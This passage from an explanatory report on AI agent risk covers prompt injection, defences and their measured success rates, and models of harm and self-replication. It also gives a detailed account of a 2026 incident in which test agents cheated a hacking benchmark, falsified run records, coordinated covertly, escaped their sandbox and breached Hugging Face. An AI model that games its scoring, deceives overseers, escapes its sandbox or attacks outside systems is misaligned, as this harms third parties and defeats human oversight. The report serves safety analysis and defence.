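Adding up the risks of separate steps also misses harm that comes from combining tools. In Mitchell and colleagues' example, an agent that can read a customer file and send an email might leak the file by accident. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, a blog post by software developer Willison (2025), describes how an outsider can cause such a leak on purpose. An agent is vulnerable to this if it can access private data, reads content that an attacker could have written, and can send data out.

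Prompt injection, a term Willison coined in 2022, means planting instructions in material that a model will process. It works because language models follow instructions in the text they read and cannot reliably tell whether an instruction comes from the user or from a web page. It differs from jailbreaking, in which the user tricks the model into breaking its rules. In the prompt injection attacks that matter most for agents, the user is the victim and may never see the planted text.

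A stranger could steal the shop's customer list by emailing its agent only if the agent reads strangers' emails, has access to customer records and can send data out. Without access to the records, the agent might follow a planted instruction to send a silly reply, but it could not reveal anyone's address. If it reads only the owner's messages, an outsider has no way to instruct it. If it cannot send anything out, it may still follow the stranger's instruction, but the data stays in the shop.

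These pairs are safe only against data theft. An agent that reads strangers' emails and can change the records might delete those records on a stranger's instructions, even if it can't send data out. The "Agents Rule of Two" also covers this case. *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*, a sponsored article in SC Media, explains that under this rule an agent should do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, reach sensitive systems, and change things outside itself. The agent that repaired the checkout broke this rule. It read an error log that could contain anything a customer had typed, had access to the shop's files, and published a new version of the site.

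A single tool can supply the whole combination, which makes it harder to check for. An email account gives an agent private messages, text from strangers and a way to send replies. Willison's example is GitHub's official Model Context Protocol server, which could read public comments, open private code and publish changes. Even a tool for reading web pages can send data out, because the address it requests can contain information. Stein's division of tools into reading and acting therefore doesn't show which agents can leak data.

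Companies have fixed most of the cases that Willison lists in their own products, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. They have much less control when users combine tools from different suppliers, which the Model Context Protocol encourages. Each tool may be reasonable on its own, and the danger appears only when somebody connects them to the same agent.

### The confused deputy

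Programmers met a version of this problem decades before language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, and they could name a file where it would save extra output. The compiler also kept its own statistics in a protected directory, so Tymshare's staff had given it permission to write there.

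The company's billing records were in a file in the same directory. A customer named that file as the destination for the extra output. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system let it overwrite the records, which the customer's own permissions would not have allowed.

In Hardy's analysis, the compiler had authority from both the customer and the company, and no way to keep the two apart. In his account, the code that saved the output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became dangerous only when somebody gave the compiler a new permission. Adding a connector can make a previously safe agent dangerous in the same way.

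Hardy proposed fixing this by replacing file names with capabilities, a computer science term unrelated to the capability of an AI model. A capability both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would use only that one. A customer with no right to the billing file could not provide a capability for it, so the trick would fail.

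An agent that reads an email from a stranger while holding its owner's password is in a similar position to the compiler. Programmers could separate the customer's request from the company's permission in the compiler, but a language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next, and nothing in that process enforces a boundary between them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls language models "inherently confusable".

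Ordinary software has a standard fix for this problem, which would have prevented the shop's apostrophe bug. The checkout pasted surnames straight into a database command, so the database treated the apostrophe in O'Brien as part of the command. An attacker could have used the same flaw, known as SQL injection, to run their own commands. The fix is to send the surname separately from the command, so that the database never treats it as an instruction. David C argues that language models may never have an equivalent fix.

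The basic pattern of prompt injection is therefore old, which counts against calling it a new causal route. There is a stronger case that the safeguards problem is new, because Hardy's approach, the best fix for the older flaw, works outside the model but not inside it. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, it should have only that party's privileges. A model reading a stranger's email would then have no more access to the shop than the stranger has.

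### Where defences stood in late 2026

How often attackers succeed depends on the model, the tools it has and how many times they can try. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants could see the conversation and knew which harmful action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less, so these rates do not show how often attacks succeed in everyday use.

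Newer models resist prompt injection better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The browser result is Anthropic's own, and 129 scenarios are too few to establish immunity. If they were a random sample of possible attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%.

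Tools can make more difference than the choice of model. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, all 200 attacks failed in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% of single attacks succeeded. When attackers had 200 attempts, they succeeded 78.6% of the time without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

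The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for strong attacks of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. The gap probably arises because some attacks fail however often they are repeated, while others work early. Even so, a defence that stops 95% of single attempts gives little protection to a shop that accepts email from anyone, because attackers can keep trying.

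Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may repeat the same attack many times. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that ran 19 models through 41,824 attack trials on long tasks, found that greater capability did not by itself make a model more resistant. Agents rarely refused planted instructions openly, and filters built for chatbots worked poorly on text hidden in an agent's surroundings. Strengthening the model's own instructions was the most effective single defence, but its effect on ordinary work varied between models.

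Defenders have also used the weakness against attackers. Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) describes an experiment in which the security company Tracebit planted text in decoy passwords to trigger attacking agents' safety rules. Across 152 runs in an imitation company network, agents completed at least one attack path in 91% of runs without the text and 15% with it. Tracebit had not tested models with their safety training removed, which might ignore such text.

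According to the article, most security researchers think that nobody can prevent prompt injection altogether. The results for Opus 5 are a reason to be less pessimistic about how often attacks succeed, but they don't show that every attack can be prevented. It is also unclear how much damage real attacks have done. SC Media calls the threat "still mostly theory", because the best-known cases are research demonstrations. It also cites a Google study that found 32% more malicious attempts on public web pages in February 2026 than in November 2025.

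If some attacks will succeed, it is safer to limit what they can achieve. The SANS and AWS guidance states that "the model is never the control" and recommends using separate software to check what each tool call would affect and block every call that no rule allows. High-impact actions go to a person for review, however confident the model is, and low-impact ones run unattended. This restores some of the doubt, delay and refusal that people provided before agents took over. In CaMeL, a similar design from Google DeepMind, the model only proposes actions, and a program with fixed rules determines whether they are carried out. SC Media reported in 2026 that no mainstream harness had adopted it.

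Such rules are easiest to write for narrow tools. For example, a rule can cap payments from a tool that only sends money. But a browser can download an invoice or malware with the same clicks, so a rule for the browser has to account for what the agent is doing. Stein warns that reviewing these calls becomes arduous for users as general-purpose tools spread, and such tools already make up half of tool downloads.

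## Conditions under which autonomous action becomes dangerous

Limiting what an agent can do works as a safeguard because harm requires several conditions to hold at once. Suppose the shop's agent deleted 212 orders, 30 of which were genuine. The agent had the database password and could write a working command. It mistook the 30 orders for duplicates, nobody intervened before the command ran, and the owner had no backup. If any of these conditions had been different, her customers would have lost little or nothing.

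Serious harm from an agent acting on its own depends on five conditions: the agent can reach something valuable, it is able to carry out the steps, it has a reason to take the harmful path, nothing stops it in time, and the effects are large or hard to reverse.

In the theoretical analysis *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) use a similar list but add persistence (how long a process keeps going) and strategic competence (the ability to anticipate and adapt to people who resist). They warn against treating such a list as a checklist for every kind of harm, because one brief action can do lasting damage and a system with little autonomy can still help a malicious user.

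### Reach and competence

An agent has reach when its output can affect something people value, whether directly or through other programs and people. Live access is the most direct route, but Sienicki and Sienicki point out that text people act on is another. An agent with read-only access to a database cannot change the records itself, but its output may go to a program that can. A list of the agent's tools is therefore weak evidence about its reach. A tester learns more by trying the agent's credentials on every system that might accept them and by tracing its output through the programs and people that receive it.

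The lack of a connection is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because a competent agent may be able to create one. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes an unreleased OpenAI model that was told to keep its test results private but hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly on GitHub. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compares such failures to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers.

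Competence means completing the whole chain of steps, which is harder than doing any one of them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a test on a computer network that simulated the target of a cyberattack. The institute hid nine short texts in the network, and finding each one required completing a further part of the attack. It reported results for the first three parts, which it tested separately. Models increasingly completed the easiest of these but rarely the other two. Those models were released no later than October 2025, and the time horizons that METR measures have grown several times longer since.

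An agent that fails a test may still be able to do the task. When the institute improved the harness around one leading model, the model's score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. A model could also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and the institute found that some models can do this when told to. It found no models reasoning about failing deliberately in more than 2,700 records of its past tests, although its method could have missed cases that left no trace in the written reasoning. The best evidence of competence would be an agent repeatedly completing the whole chain of steps in a faithful copy of the real system, with the usual defences running.

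### Reasons for taking the harmful path

An agent that can do harm usually has no reason to. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, distinguish four ways in which AI might come to do severe harm. They work at Google DeepMind and are mainly concerned with future systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, but the distinctions also apply to present agents:

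- Misuse: a user tells the system to do something harmful.
- Misalignment: the system knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend.
- Mistakes: the system does harm without realising it. An agent that runs a power grid might overload a line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance.
- Structural risks: the harm comes from the way several people, organisations or AI systems interact, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

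The agent deleted the 30 orders by mistake. If it had recognised them as genuine and deleted them anyway, so that its final report could show no remaining duplicates, it would have been misaligned, even though the command and the loss would have been identical. Better information and more testing should prevent most mistakes, but they may not help against misalignment. For that, Shah and colleagues recommend training the model better, and also limiting its access and monitoring it, as a company would with an untrustworthy insider.

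Shah and colleagues expect mistakes to cause severe harm much less often than misuse or misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering has already made it extremely rare for human mistakes to do so. They define severe harm as harm to humanity as a whole, and a mistake can still ruin a business. They also say that their four categories of risk overlap and omit some cases. Prompt injection fits them poorly because the attacker is a third party rather than the user.

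Finding out why an agent did something takes more than a record of its commands. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data. The researchers would try to establish what caused the behaviour, whether the agent tried to deceive anyone, and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. The shop owner could run a small version of this test by repeating the job in a copy of the shop, with a note saying that the 30 orders are genuine. If the agent still deletes them, lack of information was probably not the cause.

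### Stops and lasting effects

A rule can block an agent's action beforehand, a person can interrupt it, or a program can cut the agent's connection. These stops are effective only if they work before the damage is done. Chris Painter, METR's president, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that agents now act so fast and in such volume that people often can't supervise them in detail. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that Painter said companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems.

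Having an off switch is therefore poor evidence that somebody will use it in time. A drill would be better evidence. The owner could have the agent start a simulated mass deletion, without warning her staff, and see whether anyone stops it before the last order would have been deleted.

The size of an effect doesn't determine whether people can reverse it. If the shop's site goes down for a day, thousands of customers notice, but they can buy coats again the next morning. If the agent sends one customer's new address to a violent former partner, nobody can take the address back, even though only one person is affected. A successful restoration from backup shows that the owner can reverse a deletion, but she also needs to know which of the agent's actions have effects outside her own systems, because a backup can't undo those.

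### A simple model

The first four conditions can be combined into an estimate of how often agents do harm:

expected harmful events = runs × P(reach) × P(competence) × P(harmful path) × P(not stopped)

Each probability applies only to the runs that met all the earlier conditions. The figures below are invented and describe a company whose agents complete a million runs a day.

| Condition | Share of runs that meet it | Runs left |
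|---|---|---|
| All runs in a day | | 1,000,000 |
| The agent can reach something valuable | 1% | 10,000 |
| It is competent to do the damage | 10% | 1,000 |
| It takes the harmful path | 0.1% | 1 |
| Nothing stops it in time | 20% | 0.2 |

The expected number of harmful events is 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.2 a day, or about 73 a year. Each run has a one in five million chance of doing harm, so nearly every user would find the agents safe.

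If the company cut every agent off from everything valuable, P(reach) and the expected number of harmful events would both be zero. The expected number would also be zero if the agents were incompetent, if they never took the harmful path, or if something always stopped them. Access is therefore necessary for this kind of harm, but no more so than the other three conditions. A tenfold reduction in any of the four probabilities also has the same effect, so reducing failed stops from 20% to 2% prevents as much harm as reducing the share of agents with reach from 1% to 0.1%. A company that earns its money from its agents' access will probably prefer to stop harmful actions more reliably than to restrict that access.

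Access is easier to control than the other factors. The shop owner can revoke a password in a minute and check that it no longer works, but she can't make the agent incompetent at deleting genuine orders without also making it useless for deleting duplicates. Testing alone can't show that the agent never takes the harmful path. To be 95% confident that it does so in fewer than one run in a thousand, she would need about 3,000 representative test runs with no harmful cases. These are good practical reasons to begin with access, but they don't show that access is what makes agents dangerous.

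The model is better for comparing safeguards than for predicting the number of accidents. If each of the four probabilities could be three times too high or too low, the true rate could be anywhere from one harmful event every 400 days to 16 a day. The model also counts every event equally, so 73 lost orders in a year give the same result as 73 emptied bank accounts. Anyone using it to set priorities also has to estimate the damage from each kind of event.

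The calculation also covers only agents that choose the harmful path without being told to. Suppose that criminals account for 100 of the million daily runs. Half of these runs have reach, because criminals look for it, and half of the agents obey the harmful request. With competence and stops as before, these runs produce 100 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 harmful events a day, more than twice as many as all the other runs together. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that using a single multiplication for every kind of AI risk would hide such differences. A company should estimate each route to harm separately and add the results.

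### When thousands of agents share one model

Multiplying average probabilities gives the right answer only if the factors are independent, and competence probably affects all the others. A competent agent can escape a sandbox on its own, which increases its reach, and it may also be harder to stop. In the example, attempts to stop an agent fail 20% of the time overall, but suppose they fail for 80% of the competent agents and only 13% of the rest. Only the competent agents can do the damage, so the last factor should be 80%, and the expected number rises from 0.2 to 0.8 a day. A company that measured this failure rate across all agents would underestimate the risk by a factor of four.

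Independence between agents is just as doubtful. Employees differ in training, habits and opinions, so a misleading instruction that fools one may not fool the next, but it is likely to fool many agents if they are copies running on one model. Sienicki and Sienicki note that systems that share a model, data or infrastructure may also share weaknesses, and that the consequences depend on the safeguards around each system.

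Suppose a faulty update makes every agent take the harmful path on one day in a thousand, and no agent takes it on any other day. The average chance of taking the harmful path is still 0.1%. But on the bad day, all 1,000 of the competent agents with reach attempt something harmful, and 200 succeed. The long-run average is the same 0.2 incidents a day, yet the company may go two years without an incident and then have 200 in one day. It would have learned almost nothing about the danger from those two years.

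The average may also be too low, because people design safeguards for normal days. If the company's reviewers can block at most 50 harmful actions a day, 950 of the 1,000 on the bad day get through, which raises the long-run average to nearly one a day. AI monitors would remove the limit on the number of reviews, but a monitor that runs on the same model as the agents may have the same blind spot.

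Agents can also influence each other directly when they share files or messages, as the hundreds of agents in the Hugging Face intrusion did. One agent can then take another's harmful step as an instruction, and a fault in a few copies can spread to the rest.

One safety advantage of running many copies of the same model is that a company can correct them all by correcting the model, whereas retraining or dismissing an employee with faulty judgment doesn't correct any others who have the same fault. The company can also withdraw every copy at once, as long as it controls them all. OpenAI pulled back the unreleased model that had posted its test results, according to Transformer.

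How strongly agents' failures are correlated depends on their settings. Agents that share a model but have different harnesses, tasks and permissions will not all fail at the same time. A company could estimate the overlap by giving agents in many different settings the same test, designed to make them fail, and counting how many do. Testing one agent a thousand times in one setting would not measure that overlap.

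### From harm to catastrophe

Even 200 harmful events in a day would not be a civilisational catastrophe. Companies would restore their data, pay compensation and turn the agents off. Sienicki and Sienicki separate the steps between such an accident and a permanent disaster: the effects would have to spread widely, people would have to fail to stop them, and society would have to be unable to recover. Each step requires its own evidence. Even the collapse of global institutions would not by itself mean extinction, because people live in many places and do not all depend on the same infrastructure.

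They express the last step as a probability. If *C* is a catastrophe caused by AI and *Q* is the chance that humanity avoids any permanent disaster once *C* has happened, then

P(permanent disaster that follows a catastrophe) = P(*C*) × (1 − *Q*)

Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disaster as human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, or a permanent loss of people's influence over their future. If a catastrophe had a 1% chance of happening and humanity had a 95% chance of recovering from it, their formula would put the chance of permanent disaster at 0.05%. These figures are only illustrative, and Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates of their own. They add a second term to the formula for permanent disasters that happen without a catastrophe. For example, people might hand over one decision after another, each for a sensible reason, until they could no longer take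 any of them back.

The five conditions would probably not be enough for agents acting on their own to cause a catastrophe. People would turn the agents off once they noticed the damage, so the agents would also have to obtain resources that nobody could take away, survive attempts to shut them down, and reach systems that society can't do without.

Self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers, would help agents with the first two. The UK AI Security Institute tests the component skills with RepliBench, a set of 20 tasks covering four stages: obtaining the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), obtaining computing power, installing a copy on it, and keeping that copy running. In some tasks the model has to buy computing power from a cloud provider or pass the identity checks that financial services require. On 11 of the tasks, the best model from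 early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

A model that succeeds at 60% of the separate tasks can have a much lower chance of replicating. If it had a 60% chance at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. With a 90% chance at two stages and 30% at the other two, the average would be the same, but the chance of completing all four would drop to 7%. The institute found this kind of unevenness in the best models, which were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install themselves and keep running. An agent's chance of replicating would be higher than these figures if it could try again after a failure, and lower if its first failure raised an alarm.

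The institute judged that the models were unlikely to replicate in real-world conditions, where they would have to complete the whole sequence undetected. Its tasks are simplified versions of the real ones, and it had found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. The results end in 2025, so they may understate what newer models can do. They are good evidence that the skills improved quickly, but much weaker evidence about how close any model is to combining them.

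An agent that successfully copied itself to a rented server would show that it can obtain resources. Surviving shutdown is harder to demonstrate, because the copy has to keep running while people who know about it try to remove it. The strongest evidence would be a competent team failing to remove the copy even with the cloud companies' cooperation. The nearest equivalent in a test is to pit an agent against defenders who are free to change passwords, disconnect machines and trace its payments.

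An agent must also have some reason to resist. Sienicki and Sienicki cite Turner and colleagues (2021), who showed that in some mathematical models of decision-making, the best strategies tend to gain power or keep options open. This is a reason to look for such behaviour, but it doesn't show that trained AI systems follow those strategies.

To show that agents can reach a critical system, such as a power grid, hospital or payment network, researchers would have to trace a route from the agents to the system's controls and establish that its operators could not take over by hand. Evidence that agents have access to money, such as the growing number of payment servers that Stein counted, is not enough. An agent that can send cryptocurrency from one user's account has far less access than it would need to control a national payment network.

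AI companies may be a more immediate example. As Transformer notes, their models increasingly help build and monitor the next generation, and Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude was writing over 80% of the company's code. A model in that position could hide a result or mislead researchers without access to anything outside the company.

### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) provides the most direct evidence about agents inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which ran from 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, the unedited reasoning those models write while they work, and information about how its staff used and monitored agents.

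METR examined whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. It grouped the evidence under means (the harmful actions agents are able to take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the attempts could succeed despite the safeguards). These correspond roughly to competence, the harmful path and the absence of an effective stop.

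METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as they could easily check their progress. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. Such an agent might have the means to start a hidden process but struggle to keep it hidden from people looking for it.

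The evidence on motive includes 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder, agents escaped sandboxes, invented results and tried to cover up what they had done. The incidents show that agents sometimes choose harmful actions, but not how often, because the total number of runs is missing. METR found that agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits on hard tasks, either to finish the task or to appear to have finished it. Most of the motives METR found would disappear once the task was over, and it knew of no agents outside artificial scenarios that had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power.

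METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. This judgment about what the agents could have done does not show that any of them started a rogue deployment.

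The difference between a small rogue deployment and a robust one matters for the risk of catastrophe. In the simple model, P(not stopped) is fixed, but in practice it should fall as a rogue deployment grows. A few agents on a corner of a company's servers use little computing power and may go unnoticed. Thousands would noticeably raise the company's bills and slow down other people's work, and staff would look for the cause. Evidence that agents can start a small rogue deployment is therefore not evidence that they could do so on a larger scale.

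The companies had some influence over the report, though less than is usual, and they couldn't veto its publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August report for METR, but Anthropic had the right to block that review or redact any part of it. METR states that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the conclusions did not change.

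But until a company approved the release of its private information, it could have left the pilot without the public finding out. Companies could also remove such information, and METR disclosed this only if it considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected some of its decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither firmly supported nor very relevant to the risk. These arrangements make the report less reliable as a picture of the whole industry, since a company with more to hide could easily have left. They are no reason to think METR's conclusions wrong, and METR stands by them.

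The conclusions may also be out of date. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026 and has studied Anthropic in more depth in the meantime. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. If so, the eight months from March to November 2026 would bring about as much progress as 16 months at the earlier rate, so it is unsafe to assume that agents still lack the means to keep a rogue deployment going. Whether they could now do so also depends on how much the companies have improved their safeguards over the same months.

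## Many agents on shared infrastructure: the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to message each other, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. A few months earlier, METR had judged that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment inside an AI company. The group in July was much larger and acted without permission for several days, though in test runs that OpenAI had started.

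Two reports on the case came out on 26 August. OpenAI's report covers events from spring to the clean-up in late July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers what the agents did and wrote until 13 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research. Both organisations study AI safety.

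### A hacking test with the safeguards off

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each task names a program and a weakness in it. The instructions require the agent to use only that weakness to break in and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded.

OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the cyber classifiers that block hacking in its public products. The agents also ran without the standing instructions and automatic review that OpenAI uses in those products. Removing these safeguards is reasonable in a capability test, because testers learn little about whether a model can hack if it refuses to try, but it leaves the sandbox as the main protection.

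About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in all, some with budgets large enough to work for days.

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve. ExploitGym estimates that in 30% to 40% of its programs, the named weakness unintentionally gives no way of reaching the flag. OpenAI found 198 tasks, or 22%, that no model had ever solved. Some of these may only be very hard, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other came from this group. An agent that keeps working on an impossible task can pass only by using forbidden methods. OpenAI also found that the longer it let agents reason, the more likely they were to join the message exchange.

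Training had also rewarded this kind of behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original, and training scored the copy as a success. OpenAI also found that agents probed systems outside their tasks increasingly often during one of the training runs used to produce the research model. So although the impossible tasks gave agents a reason to cheat, some of their tendency to cheat existed before the test.

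### Two months of warnings

The sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet. But programs often need standard components, so OpenAI let its agents download these from an internal package server running Artifactory. Many agents shared one login, and they could write to the server as well as read from it.

On 8 May, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't access. It tried to reach the internet through the package server, failed, and left a file behind. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking for a missing file. Others soon found such notes and added their own. The shared login gave them permission to do this. By 26 May, agents were reaching the internet through a flaw in the server, partly by using information in the notes. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity around the same time.

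Agents being tested on ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the server on 26 June. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, and the responders worked out that agents in the test were using the server as a message board and as a route into the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The agents' traffic crashed the server on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, replaced it with a fresh copy, withdrew the shared login from new work and blocked the route to administrator rights. It resumed the hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet a few minutes after midnight (UTC).

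According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at this point that the message board existed or understand why it mattered. But OpenAI's responders had identified the board on 27 June. So two weeks before the attack, staff had an alarm, a correct explanation and the power to stop the test. They treated the problem as a server flaw, repaired it, and then gave agents with the same training another shared server.

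### What the agents could do together

On the evening of 8 July, an agent concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed other agents using the new server, so it created a folder whose name was a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages in this way. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Most of the agents that OpenAI had started never used the board.

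Within hours, the group had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into the program. The agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flags, so they did not simply submit them. OpenAI had not installed such a check, and the agents could have got a perfect score by cheating on the first night. Most of what they did afterwards, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to get round the check they had wrongly inferred. They also tried to falsify the records of their own runs, mainly to deceive the scorer, and about 7% of the agents studied succeeded in small tests.

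The agents soon divided the work among themselves. An agent with the same task as the board's founder, but a much larger budget, received the founder's notes and took over its work. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Other agents passed parts of these on, and nine out of 30 agents picked at random had received work that came from it. The agents had set words for claiming a job, pausing it and vetoing someone else's plan. After one of them accidentally posted under another's name on 13 July, some began signing their messages cryptographically. Agents often followed these conventions sensibly, but one announced a risky step and gave the others only about 40 seconds to object.

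An agent working alone could not have obtained some of the results. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it never sees how the scorer handles it. In a group, some agents could submit early and arrange for information about the scoring to reach those still running. One of these attempts revealed the beginning of the command that starts the scorer. The agents that volunteered, sometimes after pressure from others, risked failing their own tasks, and several crashed their own runs in such experiments. Wijk and colleagues find it hard to say how much the coordination helped overall. In the period they studied, the group never found a general way to deceive the scorer.

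Agents that share discoveries can be far more likely to complete an attack than agents that work separately. Suppose an attack requires three discoveries, and each of 1,200 agents independently has a 0.1% chance of making each one, a figure chosen for illustration. A single agent has a one in a billion chance of making all three. If the agents work separately, the chance that any of them does so is still only about one in 800,000. If every agent can use every discovery, the group needs each one to be made only once. The chance that at least one agent makes a given discovery is about 70%, so the group's chance of getting all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. That chance would probably be lower for agents that run on one model, since they tend to overlook the same things.

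### The intrusion and its discovery

On 10 July, an agent found working login credentials of Hugging Face users left exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent got one of the company's servers to reveal private information. A second agent repeated the method and shared it, and that afternoon a third ran its own commands on a Hugging Face machine.

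Before the first success, about 20% of the agents on the board were involved in the attack. Within hours of it, the share rose to over 90%. Nobody could have predicted that jump by testing agents one at a time, because it depended on what other agents had found.

The agents eventually ran code on 41 production workers, the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face's users. They downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials for databases, cloud accounts and the company's internal messaging system. They got from a single worker to administrator-level access in several parts of the network in less than 13 hours. On the way, they took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running and used somebody's account at another, unnamed company to store files.

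At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that had done the most to coordinate the attack. Something outside the agents probably ended their runs, but Wijk and colleagues do not know what. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attackers had reached OpenAI's data.

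OpenAI found out what had happened because agents were by then attacking OpenAI too. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving the package server. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the test. The next day, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI disclosed the connection on 21 July.

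The alert came eight days after the agents' first command on Hugging Face's machines. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that a similar delay could have worse consequences at a bank or a hospital. OpenAI says that its current system, which uses AI to check agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is some evidence that the system works, but OpenAI made this assessment already knowing what to look for.

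### Which parts needed live access

Most of the agents' cooperation did not depend on a connection to the outside world.

| What the agents did | What they needed for it |
|---|---|
| Found each other, exchanged messages and divided up the work | A server that all of them could read and write to |
| Continued the work of agents that had stopped | Storage that outlasted a single run |
| Crashed the package server | Access to a system that other OpenAI projects relied on |
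| Found the exposed credentials and logged in with them | The internet |
| Ran code at Hugging Face and copied its data | The internet, and weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems |

In a perfectly sealed sandbox with the same server, the agents could still have built the message board and tried to cheat, but the main damage would have been a useless test and a broken server. With internet access but no shared server, agents could still have overstepped, but probably on a smaller scale. On 13 May, for example, an agent whose training task allowed web access came across someone's exposed Hugging Face credential and used it to look for a missing file. That agent needed only live access, while an attack by 700 agents also required a way to share what each of them found.

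The package server supplied both. It needed internet access to fetch new components, and the agents used its connection to get out of the sandbox. A reviewer who looked only at the agents' tools would have seen a way to install software but no web browser. OpenAI has since removed the server from its research sandboxes.

Material stored on the server remained useful to other agents after the original ones had stopped. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found what earlier agents had left there and used it to regain administrator rights without repeating the original break-in. Wiping the server between runs would have prevented this, but cutting the internet connection would not have.

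The damage was familiar, since human hackers also steal credentials and copy private code. Groups of them share discoveries too. The stronger case for novelty is how the attack came about. Nobody had assembled this group of agents. OpenAI had given them separate tasks and meant to isolate them, and no person ordered or approved the attack. The claim that nobody could have foreseen it is more doubtful, given what OpenAI's staff saw in May and June. The speed is hard to judge without knowing how long a skilled human team would have taken against the same defences.

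### Why the agents joined, and why a few did not

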